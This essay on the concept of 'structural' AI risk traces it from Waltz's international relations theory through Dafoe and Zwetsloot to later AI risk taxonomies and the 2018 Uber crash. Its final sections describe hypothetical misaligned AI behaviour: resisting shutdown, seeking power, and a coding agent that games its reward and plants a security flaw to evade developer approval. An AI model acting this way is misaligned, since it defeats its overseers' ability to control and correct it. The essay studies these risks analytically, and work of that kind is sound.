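Waltz responded to the low death rate among states by arguing that states can lose rank without dying. The fittest are more likely to rise to the top and stay there, and the states at the top influence how the rest behave. Rendall thinks this is a good reply but argues that it changes the theory, because success now means being influential, and the policies that make a state influential are often not the ones that keep it safe.

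He compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden stopped competing with the other great powers after its seventeenth-century peak and had three fairly tranquil centuries. Prussia kept competing, united Germany under its rule, twice tried to dominate Europe and ended in partition. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security, but Prussia did far more to shape European politics. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, complained that if Germany would not take a firmer stand, it might as well become a client of Japan and make money in peace, a course that might well have left Germans safer.

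Rendall concludes that states that become and remain great powers tend to behave as if they were seeking influence. Their leaders need not see it that way and may sincerely believe they are defending themselves or spreading a faith. He compares them to gamblers at the high-stakes tables in Monte Carlo. Anyone who wanted a secure income would have stayed away, so an observer who doesn't know the players' motives can still predict that they will bet heavily.

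Selection also takes place inside states, where politicians compete for office. European monarchs before the late nineteenth century were wary of nationalism because it threatened their legitimacy, although the French Revolution had shown how much it could strengthen an army. Rendall argues that voters in democracies have more recently tended to reward leaders who keep them safe, which works against the international pressure to expand. A leader who must take risks abroad to stay in power will take them or lose office to someone who will, whereas Waltz had assumed that leaders would do what the state's survival required.

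Rendall's theory accounts for reckless great powers better than one in which every state seeks security, but it is hard to test. He defines a state's fitness as its expected influence, which nobody can observe, and there have been too few great powers to estimate it from results. If ambitious states are the ones that reach the top, as he argues, the eagerness of great powers to compete does not show that any state in their position would have to, though people often infer that it does.

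### Does a more competitive system spread technology faster?

Most evidence for socialization and selection comes from hand-picked cases. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, looks for their effect across two centuries. Milner and Solstad ask why many countries adopt many new technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. New technology usually threatens an established industry, which lobbies the government to block it. They propose that governments resist this lobbying more when power is spread evenly among states, because each government then faces more rivals strong enough to threaten it.

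In their formal model, a government chooses a level of support *s* for a new technology, from 0, which means blocking it, to 1. Established firms want less support and consumers want more. With probability *p*, the country falls into a dispute with another state, whose strength the model draws at random from the range −γ to γ. A small γ means that states are closely matched. Competitiveness is τ = *p*/γ, and the government picks the *s* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

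3*V*(*s*; τ) + *g*_f(*s*) + *g*_c(*s*)

*V* is the expected result of a possible dispute, and the other two terms are what firms and consumers gain or lose from the technology itself. *V* counts three times because the government, firms and consumers all want their country to do well in a dispute. Within *V*, the value of extra technology rises in proportion to τ. So when disputes become more likely or rivals more evenly matched, the need for defence outweighs more of the firms' resistance, and support rises.

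To test this, they tracked twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in some 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They measured adoption as the yearly change in the number of units per person. Their measure of concentration uses each state's share π of the world's military spending, soldiers, population, urban population, iron and steel output, and energy use. For *n* states it is

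√[(Σπ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)],

which is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything. Over the period it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

Adoption was faster when concentration was lower. A fall of one standard deviation in concentration, from 0.28 to 0.24, was associated with a rise in yearly adoption from 4.26 to 5.6 per cent, or almost a third. Comparable changes in democracy, war or civil war were associated with smaller differences. As the theory predicts, the relationship became about 20 per cent stronger when the analysis excluded televisions and cash machines, which do little for a country's defence. Past changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but past adoption did not help predict concentration.

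The statistical evidence is weaker than the count of more than 80,000 observations suggests, because concentration has only one value each year for the whole world. The study therefore really compares 188 years, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Milner and Solstad also found the relationship in yearly world averages, but it shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy. Their measure of power also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, but the result held when they left both out.

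The historical case is Sweden, where by 1853 parliament had been rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years. The Crimean War broke out that October, and parliament soon approved large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Legislators had long known that trains could move troops, so they were responding to a new danger rather than to new knowledge of the technology. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue. The case is good evidence that fear of war can break a political deadlock. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the concentration of power, which had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. A war involving Russia would have alarmed Sweden however evenly power was spread.

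The study is about adopting technology from abroad. Milner and Solstad found no link between concentration and the invention of their twenty technologies. They also think their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make chipmaking equipment, because the few states that have it can restrict its transfer. Their result therefore gives more support to the idea that competition makes governments adopt useful AI systems than to the idea that it makes them race to invent new ones.

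### Dafoe's theory of technological change

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later helped bring the word "structural" into discussions of AI risk, combined selection and imitation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He wanted to explain why technology seems to develop along paths that nobody chose. Historians who study an invention closely find people arguing, choosing and changing their minds, while scholars who compare whole centuries find long trends that hardly respond to anyone's choices. Dafoe thought both groups could be right if competition eventually corrects the choices that leave a society weak, a theory he called military-economic adaptationism.

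The theory depends on three conditions. Societies must differ in how they use technology, so that there is something to select from. Some of those uses must bring military or economic strength. Competition must be intense enough that weaker societies either lose resources to stronger ones or change how they use technology. If any of these conditions fails, a society can keep the technology it prefers.

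In Dafoe's account, selection can work without anyone being conquered, because people can foresee defeat and adapt beforehand. He calls this vicarious selection, a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. Aircraft designers, for example, test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they do not have to learn from a crash. Governments do something similar when they study foreign wars or run exercises against an imagined enemy. Anticipation could explain how selection influences states even though they almost never die, but it also makes the theory difficult to test. A government that arms because it has correctly foreseen a danger can look much like one that arms because its leaders admire military greatness. Dafoe acknowledged this problem in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

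He chose Japan as his main case because the outside pressure there was easy to see. Japanese armies used firearms widely in the sixteenth century. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and paid gunsmiths to stop making guns. This arrangement suited a social order that put the sword-carrying samurai at the top, and it lasted more than two hundred years. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships that could move against the wind and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He promised to return with more ships and did so the next year. After fifteen years of conflict, reformers overthrew the shogunate in 1868 and set out to learn everything they could from Western industry and armies, and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia.

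Dafoe says that Japan lost the technology of firearms, which goes too far. The historian David Howell has shown that Tokugawa villagers owned many guns, which they used to scare animals away from their crops. But Japan did stop developing firearms for war, and that is enough for the argument. The case also shows how slowly selection can work. The sea protected Japan, and a state on the open plains of Asia could not have fallen so far behind and survived. Pressure does not guarantee a response, either. Britain gave China a similar demonstration in the Opium War of 1839–42, and China's rulers reformed much more slowly than Japan's.

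Dafoe's other example is Britain's electricity supply, which he takes from the historian Thomas Hughes. Many small local power companies suited British ideas of local government but were costly to run. Britain kept them until the demands of war made the cost too high, and then built a national grid. In the interview, Dafoe places the change in the Second World War, but in his 2015 article he names the First. The First fits the history better, since Parliament passed the law that set up the grid in 1926.

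In 2015 Dafoe added two qualifications. Military competition is milder than it used to be, so societies have more freedom to choose. Economic competition constrains them least where governments regulate markets, because regulation can protect choices that would be a disadvantage in open competition. In 2025 he restated the theory in reply to the saying that technology only opens a door. He agreed, but said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and that fear of invasion hardly affects its housing plans. Dafoe accepted that military competition has declined a lot, but replied that a warning about losing ground to an adversary can still move governments to reform.

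### AI companies and states

Dafoe's conditions apply unevenly to AI companies. The companies differ in their methods and caution, and a popular product quickly brings in customers and investment. It is less certain that companies profit from putting speed ahead of safety. Skipping a month of tests brings revenue forward, but customers may leave a company whose product harms them. There are also only a few leading developers, unlike the hundred firms in the invented example, and some can survive a bad year. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to a company that was rich long before it sold access to AI models. Selection among such companies works mainly through loss of market share, staff and investment, and through managers who copy rivals for fear of those losses.

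States differ more from one another than AI companies do, and AI that improves weapons or raises output would give some states an advantage. But a major nuclear power that fell a few years behind would be very unlikely to disappear, so elimination puts little direct pressure on it. Almost all the pressure comes from anticipation, as officials imagine where a rival's progress may lead and act on that. They may foresee the danger correctly, as Japan's reformers did after 1853, or see a danger that doesn't exist.

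Companies also differ from states in having a government above them that could relieve the pressure. It can require every AI company in its territory to run the same safety tests, so that a careful company does not lose business at home by running them. Nobody can impose such a rule on all governments. A government that fears a foreign rival may also decline to impose it on its own companies, and the pressure among states then reaches companies that could otherwise have been careful.

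## How the word "structural" entered the discussion of AI risk

Dafoe's 2015 theory was about technology in general. In February 2019, he and Remco Zwetsloot, then a doctoral student in political science at Yale, published a short article about AI on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. Their article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019), proposed a "structural perspective" on the dangers of AI, and later writers credit them with introducing the idea of structural risk. Their argument is much like Waltz's, although they do not mention him.

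### What accidents and misuse leave out

At the time, most people who wrote about the dangers of AI divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI for harmful purposes, such as faking a video to disrupt politics or fitting a drone with explosives. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Policy on misuse focused on keeping dangerous tools from bad actors, while policy on accidents focused on building systems that engineers can understand and that do not fail badly in new conditions.

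Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division left out harms that can occur without malice or malfunction. It also directs attention to the last cause of a harm, the person who misused a tool or the system that failed, and so to remedies such as ethical guidelines and punishment. Earlier causes include the incentives and surroundings in which people make their choices, which is roughly what Zwetsloot and Dafoe mean by structure. Their example is the view, which historians still debate, that interlocking railway timetables pushed governments into hasty, all-or-nothing mobilisation in 1914, although the trains worked as intended.

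Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe influence running in two directions. In one, AI can change the situation in which governments and companies act. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. A state deters attack if it can still retaliate after being hit, so it hides its missiles and submarines. AI that sifts sensor data quickly might help a rival find them. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. War could then break out without any AI system having failed or taken part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this is. Their other examples include AI that helps attackers more than defenders in computer networks, and AI that favors big companies and so leads to monopoly.

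The situation also affects how people build and use AI. Engineers may disable a safety feature because it makes their product look worse than a rival's, as Uber's engineers did before a fatal crash in 2018. Governments may do something similar with weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Robert Work, a former American deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. Work knew such systems could fail, but his policy depended on what other governments did, as in the fifth premise of Waltz's argument.

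### The avalanche and the one-agent test

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural perspective from the other two by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents assume that the danger would fall considerably if a malicious user lost access or an engineer took more care. Those who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations it would hardly fall at all. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Waltz would call the steep slope a permissive cause and the skier who sets off the slide the immediate one.

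How much one agent matters depends partly on how many there are. Suppose each of five developers has a 20 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the chance falls only to 59 per cent. If there were only two developers, the same change would lower it from 36 per cent to 20 per cent.

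The risk in this example stays high because several developers could each cause the harm, even though none of them are competing. A crowded slope is likewise dangerous even if no skier is racing. The one-agent test therefore detects danger from the number of developers as well as from rivalry between them, and the two call for different remedies. Better training for every developer would help when the danger comes from numbers, but it would help much less if developers who applied it lost out to competitors.

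The test can also miss competitive pressure. Uber's engineers were under pressure to impress, yet if they had left the emergency brake switched on, the crash might not have happened. A better test for pressure, and one closer to Waltz's reasoning about position, is to ask whether another person of ordinary character in the same job would probably do the same.

### How much the idea owes to Waltz

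The best evidence of a link to Waltz is Dafoe's 2015 paper, which predates the article and cites *Theory of International Politics* for the claim that competition constrains leaders whatever their goals. Dafoe therefore knew Waltz's argument and had already applied it to technology.

The 2019 passage that comes closest to Waltz is about regulation. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives that make people take risks. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that countries lack "an overarching legitimate authority" that could help put even an ideal set of rules into effect. Waltz called this condition anarchy, a word the passage does not use. Both men also came from international relations, where Waltz's argument is standard. Dafoe had studied the causes of war and of peace among liberal states, and in a 2017 talk on AI he described himself as "a scholar of international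 relations".

But Zwetsloot and Dafoe call their perspective structural because it concerns what social scientists call structure, as opposed to agency, the choices of particular people. That contrast is much broader than Waltz's theory, and sociologists apply it to class, law and custom. The political scientist Alexander Wendt made it a central topic in international relations in 1987, and Waltz was one of the main theorists he criticized. So a specialist in that field might well think of Waltz on reading about the contrast, though a sociologist would have no reason to.

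Some of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions are also closer to the work of Robert Jervis, who in 1978 set out two conditions that make the security dilemma better or worse: whether attack is easier than defence, and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Waltz counted neither condition as part of structure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether a technology makes defensive and offensive preparations harder to tell apart, and worry that AI will help attackers more than defenders.

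Dafoe's earlier work on AI shows that he could reach much of the argument without a theory of anarchy. He opened his 2017 talk with the death tolls of past wars, but he reached the subject of races through AI safety. He conjectured that developers could make a powerful system pursue the right goals if they had enough time to test it before release, and almost certainly could not if they had too little. If so, safety depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to run the tests, and thus on the competition they face. For support, he quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who feared that companies or governments in a race would cut corners on safety.

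A year later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda for the new field, described the extreme risks of AI as negative externalities, economists' term for harm to people other than those who cause it. Its discussion of races cites a model of AI development by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman and points to economic work on auctions, patent races and market competition. It comes closest to Waltz in a remark that customary law is unlikely to govern cooperation between great powers because they recognise no international court.

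Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not name Waltz in their 2019 article, which proves little because it was a short piece for general readers. It is more telling that Dafoe also left him out of a long academic chapter. *AI Governance*, written in 2022 for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, calls anarchy the "enduring structural condition" of great powers and credits the idea to international relations scholars in general. It also uses "structural risk" for the danger that a race will lead developers to neglect safety, and cites the 2019 article for it. Its references include "Anarchy as Architect", a forthcoming paper by Dafoe and two colleagues, but nothing by Waltz. The chapter connects the two uses of "structural" more closely than the 2019 article did, but it was written three years later and so cannot show what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind when they chose the word.

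The similarity to Waltz probably comes from shared training. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worked in a field that Waltz had helped to form, and one of them had cited him on this point. There is no evidence that they took the term or the perspective directly from him, and at least as much of the argument about races came from economics and the AI safety community.

### Where the meanings differ

Structure in the AI sense exists inside countries as well as between them. An engineer who fears for his career is under structural pressure, and so is a company that may lose customers to a rival, though both have a government above them. Waltz's theory of international politics doesn't cover either case. A structural risk in the AI sense may therefore be fairly easy to reduce. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that the biggest obstacle at home is usually that regulators lack resources and competence, which a government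 can fix with money and hiring. Only the international cases involve the obstacle Waltz thought practically immovable, the lack of a government above the parties. Even there, Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful than he was, and they point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also treat technology differently from Waltz, who kept it at the unit level. For them, a technology that exposes hidden submarines changes the structure of the situation because it changes what a frightened government has reason to do. Their usage is closer to Snyder's idea of a structural modifier, and it lets them describe important changes even when the number of great powers stays the same.

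They also count political and social arrangements as structure. Peace between democracies is therefore much less of a problem for them than for Waltz, since they can include democratic institutions among the structures that affect how governments behave. They avoid the problem partly because they claim less. Waltz's theory predicts balancing, and historical evidence can contradict it. They offer a perspective, which may be unhelpful but can't be refuted because it is a set of questions to ask.

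### From a perspective to a category

Other writers soon began to treat "structural risks" as a category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks as risks that organisations need to manage, citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that structural risks deserve separate attention because they could arise even if developers design advanced AI safely and people use it responsibly.

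Sam Clarke, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jess Whittlestone tried to clear up the confusion in their post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022). They define structural factors as incentives that make actors, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to do harm. On this definition almost any risk can have structural causes, including accidents and misuse, so it makes no sense to ask, as some people had, what share of the danger from AI is structural. A funder could instead ask how far improving incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other ways of spending the money.

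Clarke and Whittlestone thought two groups of risks were worth naming, based on the two directions in the 2019 article. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as scenarios in which companies hand more and more control to AI systems because they cannot otherwise keep up. The second is "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, such as a nuclear war that breaks out because AI has exposed hidden weapons. Both groups can include accidents and misuse. In a later comment under the post, Clarke called the abstraction mostly unnecessary and confusing, and said it was enough to remember that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or bad incentives, and often through all three.

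Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, went the other way and built a classification. He describes structural risks as a distinct category and divides them into three:

1. Antecedent structural causes, where existing conditions lead to a dangerous use or release of AI. A company might release an untested model because of a race, or developers might publish a powerful model because their profession values openness.
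2. Antecedent AI system causes, where AI changes society or the balance of power. Examples are social media algorithms that push users towards extreme content, and tools that make it easier to design chemical weapons.
3. Harmful feedback loops, where the two kinds of cause reinforce each other.

Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the drivers behind all three, and he traces these drivers from individuals and companies up to states and the whole world. His framework comes from research on complex systems, which studies how many interacting parts produce effects that none would produce alone. It owes little to Waltz, though both men are interested in outcomes that nobody intended.

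The feedback loops are Kilian's most useful addition, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described each direction of influence separately. In one of Kilian's examples, China removed barriers between civilian research and its armed forces, which increased distrust in the West. The United States then restricted the sale of advanced chips, which sped up China's effort to make its own. Kilian draws these loops as diagrams, with a plus sign on an arrow if one thing increases another and a minus sign if it reduces it. Researchers can check each arrow as a separate claim.

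The signs in a diagram do not show how strong a loop is, however. Suppose a new rivalry adds some pressure to race, and each trip round the loop adds 80 per cent as much as the one before. The total pressure levels off at five times the original amount. If each trip adds 110 per cent as much, the pressure grows until something outside the loop stops it. Kilian proposes an index of structural risk and computer simulations as next steps, and he would need numbers of this sort to distinguish a race that levels off from one that keeps escalating.

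The boundaries of the category are less satisfactory. Kilian says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so his third type overlaps with the other two. He also says that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, so the category covers nearly everything. He concedes that structural risk may be clearer as a perspective than as a category, and that sorting cases by which cause came first is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Waltz's reply to Ruggie, that a definition of structure can include too much, also applies here. Other writers have kept both senses. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) presents the problem in its title as a particular structural risk, but also recommends a structural perspective because many risks depend on one another.

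Turning the structural perspective into a category of risk has made it easier to use in policy, because an organisation can put a named risk on a list and make someone responsible for it. The category may also make it easier to excuse people. Commenting on AI researcher David Krueger's 2023 post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah observed that people still blame Boeing when they describe the 737 MAX failures as accidents, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not argue that pressure removes responsibility, and a company that drops a safety test for fear of a rival has still decided to do so.

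## Levels of analysis and the sorting of AI risks

People who sort AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks face a problem that students of international politics have argued about since the early 1960s. A war has causes in people, governments and the system of states, which are Waltz's three images, and a scholar has to decide which of these to study and whether findings about one can be added to findings about another. Political scientists call the scale at which an explanation places its main cause its level of analysis. Misuse, accident and structure match Waltz's images poorly, which suggests that they are not levels in this sense. This matters to anyone who asks what share of the danger from AI belongs to each category.

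### Singer's two levels

The term became standard after the American political scientist J. David Singer published *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* (1961). Singer wrote that an observer in any field can study the parts or the whole, such as the cars or the traffic jam. In international relations, the parts are states and the whole is the international system. He complained that his colleagues moved between the two, and to social classes and individuals, whenever it suited them, without noticing how this affected their conclusions.

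Singer wanted a model to describe events accurately, explain them and help predict them. He compared description to map-making. No flat map can show the globe without distortion, so the map-maker has to choose where distortion will do least harm. When description and explanation conflict, he gave priority to explanation. He thought prediction the least demanding, since anyone can predict that a car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator, without knowing how an engine works. He rated the two levels as follows:

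| | The international system | The state |
|---|---|---|
| Description | More complete, with less detail | Richer in detail, less coherent |
| Explanation | Weaker, because it mostly yields correlations | Stronger, because it can trace how governments make policy |
| Prediction | About as good as the other | About as good as the other |

Scholars who study the system tend to exaggerate its influence and to treat states as billiard balls that all react alike. They may find that governments arm when rivals do, but they can't be sure of the cause without examining how officials saw the rival and what they decided. Scholars who study states tend to exaggerate the differences between them, crediting their own country with virtues and its adversary with vices. Singer saw this in most of the American textbooks that had been published since 1945. Both mistakes are easy to make about AI. An analyst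 who looks only at the race may assume that every developer would behave the same way. Analysts who study only the developers may be too quick to conclude that those in their own country are the careful ones.

Singer thought the choice of level should depend on the research, and he did not say which level was better. But he thought nobody should change levels in the middle of a study, because statements from different levels cannot simply be added together. One of his examples was that the system tends to divide into two camps when two of the strongest states are in conflict. Another was that a strong state in conflict with an equal tends to press its weaker neighbours to join its side. Both describe the same events, and one may follow from the other, but they need different evidence. A scholar who counted them as separate findings might be counting the same thing twice.

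### Waltz's objection

Waltz had already replaced "levels" with "images", at his wife's suggestion, by the time Singer's article appeared. He explained in 2001 that an image is a mental picture that leaves some things out to concentrate on what seems fundamental.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz objected that Singer's approach made the choice of level of analysis a matter of the investigator's taste. He argued that this choice has to depend on the subject, because a study confined to states misses the effects of how those states are arranged.

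This is a little unfair to Singer, who had written that the choice could not rest on "whim or caprice" and set out the drawbacks of each level. But Singer was asking which level is more useful for a given study, while Waltz was asking which causes matter most. A researcher can choose to study one level without claiming that the most important causes are found there.

The word "level" also covers two questions that are easy to confuse: what a scholar wants to explain, and where the cause lies. *"Level of Analysis" and "Unit of Analysis"* (2007) draws a related distinction between how to study something and what to study, and complains that scholars use the two terms interchangeably. Singer's statements about the two camps differ in what they explain, which is the shape of the system in one and the conduct of a single state in the other. Waltz's images all explain the same thing, war, and differ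 in where they place the cause. An invented example about AI companies shows that the two questions are independent:

| To be explained | Cause inside the companies | Cause outside them |
|---|---|---|
| One company shortened its tests | Its chief executive was impatient | A rival was about to release a model |
| Most companies test only briefly | Their managers learned the same habits | Customers reward speed and no regulator requires longer tests |

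Some writers use "structural risk" for the cause of a harm, and others use it for the kind of harm.

### Misuse, accident and structure as images

The AI risk categories at first resemble Waltz's images. Misuse comes from somebody's bad motive, like the wars that first-image writers traced to human wickedness. Accidents come from the failure of an organization or machine, and their nearest equivalent is the second image, which places the causes of war inside the state. Structural risk comes from the surroundings in which people act, as war does in the third image.

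But governments can misuse AI too, for example by using it to spy on their critics, and a second-image writer would explain this by the kind of government involved. Waltz's first image includes stupidity as well as malice, so an engineer's careless error would belong there, although most people who write about AI would call the result an accident.

Accidents have no clear counterpart among the images. Waltz was explaining wars, which governments nearly always start on purpose, and second-image theories explain why certain kinds of government choose to fight. An accident caused by a faulty sensor involves no such choice. The word "accident" also means only that nobody intended the harm, whatever its cause. A tired operator, a badly run company or a race between companies could each lead to one.

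"Misuse" and "accident" therefore classify a risk by whether somebody intended the harm, while "structural" classifies it by its causes. A risk can easily be both accidental and structural.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, separates these questions by describing each risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to one category. Accident and misuse are the two values of the intent dimension. "Structural" belongs to a different dimension, which records whether harm follows a direct path or arises through feedback loops and cascading failures. A third dimension, polarity, records whether one agent or several are involved, though in international relations the word refers to the number of great powers. The other four are whether the danger comes from a model's ability or its failure, whether it comes from humans or AI, whether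 it spreads to outsiders, and whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

Classifying a risk along these dimensions still takes judgement. Chin classifies the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons as intentional, direct and the work of a single agent, which fits a terrorist better than a government that builds such weapons because its rival has them. Chin also classifies the harm as mostly confined to those directly involved, which fits an epidemic poorly. But a reader can dispute one of these labels and keep the rest, which is harder when each risk has only one label.

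### When the AI is an actor

None of Waltz's images covers a machine that pursues its own aims, the danger many AI researchers worry about most.

Two well-known classifications add a category for structural risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the sources of catastrophe, with their causes in parentheses, into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental or structural), organizational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Dafoe co-wrote this paper, and its definition of structural risk is close to the one-agent test that he and Zwetsloot had proposed.

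| Nearest image | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People and their motives | Malicious use | Misuse |
| The organization or system that failed | Organizational risks | Mistakes |
| The environment | AI race | Structural risks |
| None | Rogue AIs | Misalignment |

The rows match only loosely. Organizational risks include leaks, thefts and poor safety culture, with Chernobyl and the *Challenger* disaster as examples. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as something an AI system does without knowing that it will cause harm, such as overloading a power line because nobody told it that the line needed repair. They say that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", because the areas group risks that call for similar remedies. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it escape would fall under both misalignment and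 misuse.

Although Hendrycks and colleagues label rogue AI an internal cause, they partly explain it by the environment. Citing the realist John Mearsheimer, they argue that even a person who wants only to survive may seek power if others might attack and nobody else can be relied on to retaliate. They apply the same argument to machines. An AI told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. In an OpenAI experiment, AI players rewarded only for staying hidden in a game of hide-and-seek learned to build shelters from objects lying around.

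Almost any goal can give an AI system a reason to seek resources, but the comparison with states is weaker than it looks. States seek power because no higher authority will protect them. An AI system does have a higher authority, the company that can retrain it or shut it down, and it would be resisting that company if it sought power. This makes it more like a subject who might rebel than a state under anarchy.

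Shah and colleagues place the causes of misalignment inside the system and its training, so in principle a developer can look for them by examining the model. For misuse, mistakes and structural risks, the developer also has to know how people are using it. Misalignment is closest to the first image, with the machine in place of the human. Waltz's main objection to the first image, that human nature stays the same while war comes and goes, does not apply here, because developers can change a model's dispositions by retraining it, and different models have different dispositions. His warning that one bad actor can spoil an arrangement among good ones still applies, since a single dangerous system might be enough.

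### Three hard cases

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers*, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, reclassified her several times and never predicted that she would cross the car's path, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

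Most classifications would count this collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian as an accident, but it had causes at every level. The safety driver was watching a video on a phone, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gave the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Uber also bore responsibility. Fortune (2019) reported that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan or separate safety division, and that Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the collision. The surroundings also contributed, since the speed limit was 45 miles an hour and the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet away.

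Zwetsloot and Dafoe used this crash as an example of competitive pressure because Uber had disabled an emergency brake. The Volvo's automatic brake was off during computer control, but Uber said, according to Streetsblog, that the brake was incompatible with Uber's own driving system. A company without rivals might have had the same problem. Uber had also prevented its own software from braking hard in an emergency, to avoid erratic driving. This fits the pressure explanation better, because a jerky ride makes a poor demonstration, but it does not show that Uber made the choice because of a rival.

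Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, competed in the same market as Uber but used two people in each test car, so competition did not force Uber to use only one. General Motors may have found the second person easier to afford, and a single comparison proves little, but this one suggests that Uber's choice had more to do with the company than with its situation.

Now suppose that an AI developer cuts its safety tests from twelve weeks to six after a rival announces a release date. Each level explains something different about the decision:

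- The rival's announcement explains why the company cut the tests that month and not earlier.
- The company's managers and investors explain why it cut them when another developer, facing the same announcement, did not.
- The lack of a legal requirement explains why developers can make such cuts at all, when aircraft makers cannot.

These explanations are compatible, and a regulator would want all of them. But the pressure in this case comes from a market, which lies between the company and the state, where Waltz's scheme has no level. Singer's distinction between parts and wholes is easier to adapt, because a company is part of a market, a market is usually part of a country's economy, and the country is part of the system of states. If the government declined to require longer tests because it feared a foreign rival, the analyst would have to go up another level.

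The hardest case is an AI agent that works around a restriction. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that writes software and earns a reward for each code change its developers adopt. It learns to get changes accepted rather than to write good code. When its developers later relax their supervision, it inserts a security flaw that lets it release code without their approval.

They classify this as misalignment because the system "knows" its developers would object, in the broad sense that it counts as knowing anything present in the model or its training. If it had no way of knowing that the restriction was deliberate, perhaps because a blocked connection looked like a network fault, its behaviour would be a mistake. If a user had told it to get past the restriction in order to do harm, the behaviour would be misuse.

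The level of the cause depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the actor. Shah and colleagues count the flawed reward as part of the system, so the cause is internal. Someone who treats only the model as the actor would say the cause was external, because the company chose to reward quantity. If the company chose that reward because customers were leaving for rivals with faster agents, part of the cause lies in the market. The agent's behaviour is the same in all three descriptions, but the remedy is retraining the model in the first, changing how the company trains its models in the second, and changing what competitors can gain by carelessness in the third.

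### Krueger's objection

Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* attacks the division into accidents and misuse. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it. He expects something in between, where people knowingly release a dangerous technology because they get the benefit and others bear most of the risk. He compares this to climate change and thinks that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural. He mainly objects to treating the two terms as the only options.

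Several readers replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. The researcher John Wentworth said the word makes him think of industrial disasters, where the danger was often painfully obvious. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, pointed out that an official commission on the "accident" at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Krueger answered that people often use the word as if it meant something unforeseeable. This disagreement is about connotations, and a writer can avoid it by saying "unintended" and then stating who was negligent.

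Byrnes also argued for keeping the distinction. Newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that somebody would use it to do so. They struggle with the idea that it could happen against the wishes of the people who switched it on, and they need a word for that possibility. Rob Bensinger proposed sorting mixed cases by outcome. If someone tries to use an AI system to become dictator and loses control of it, the case would count as an accident, because that person's intentions no longer affect what happens.

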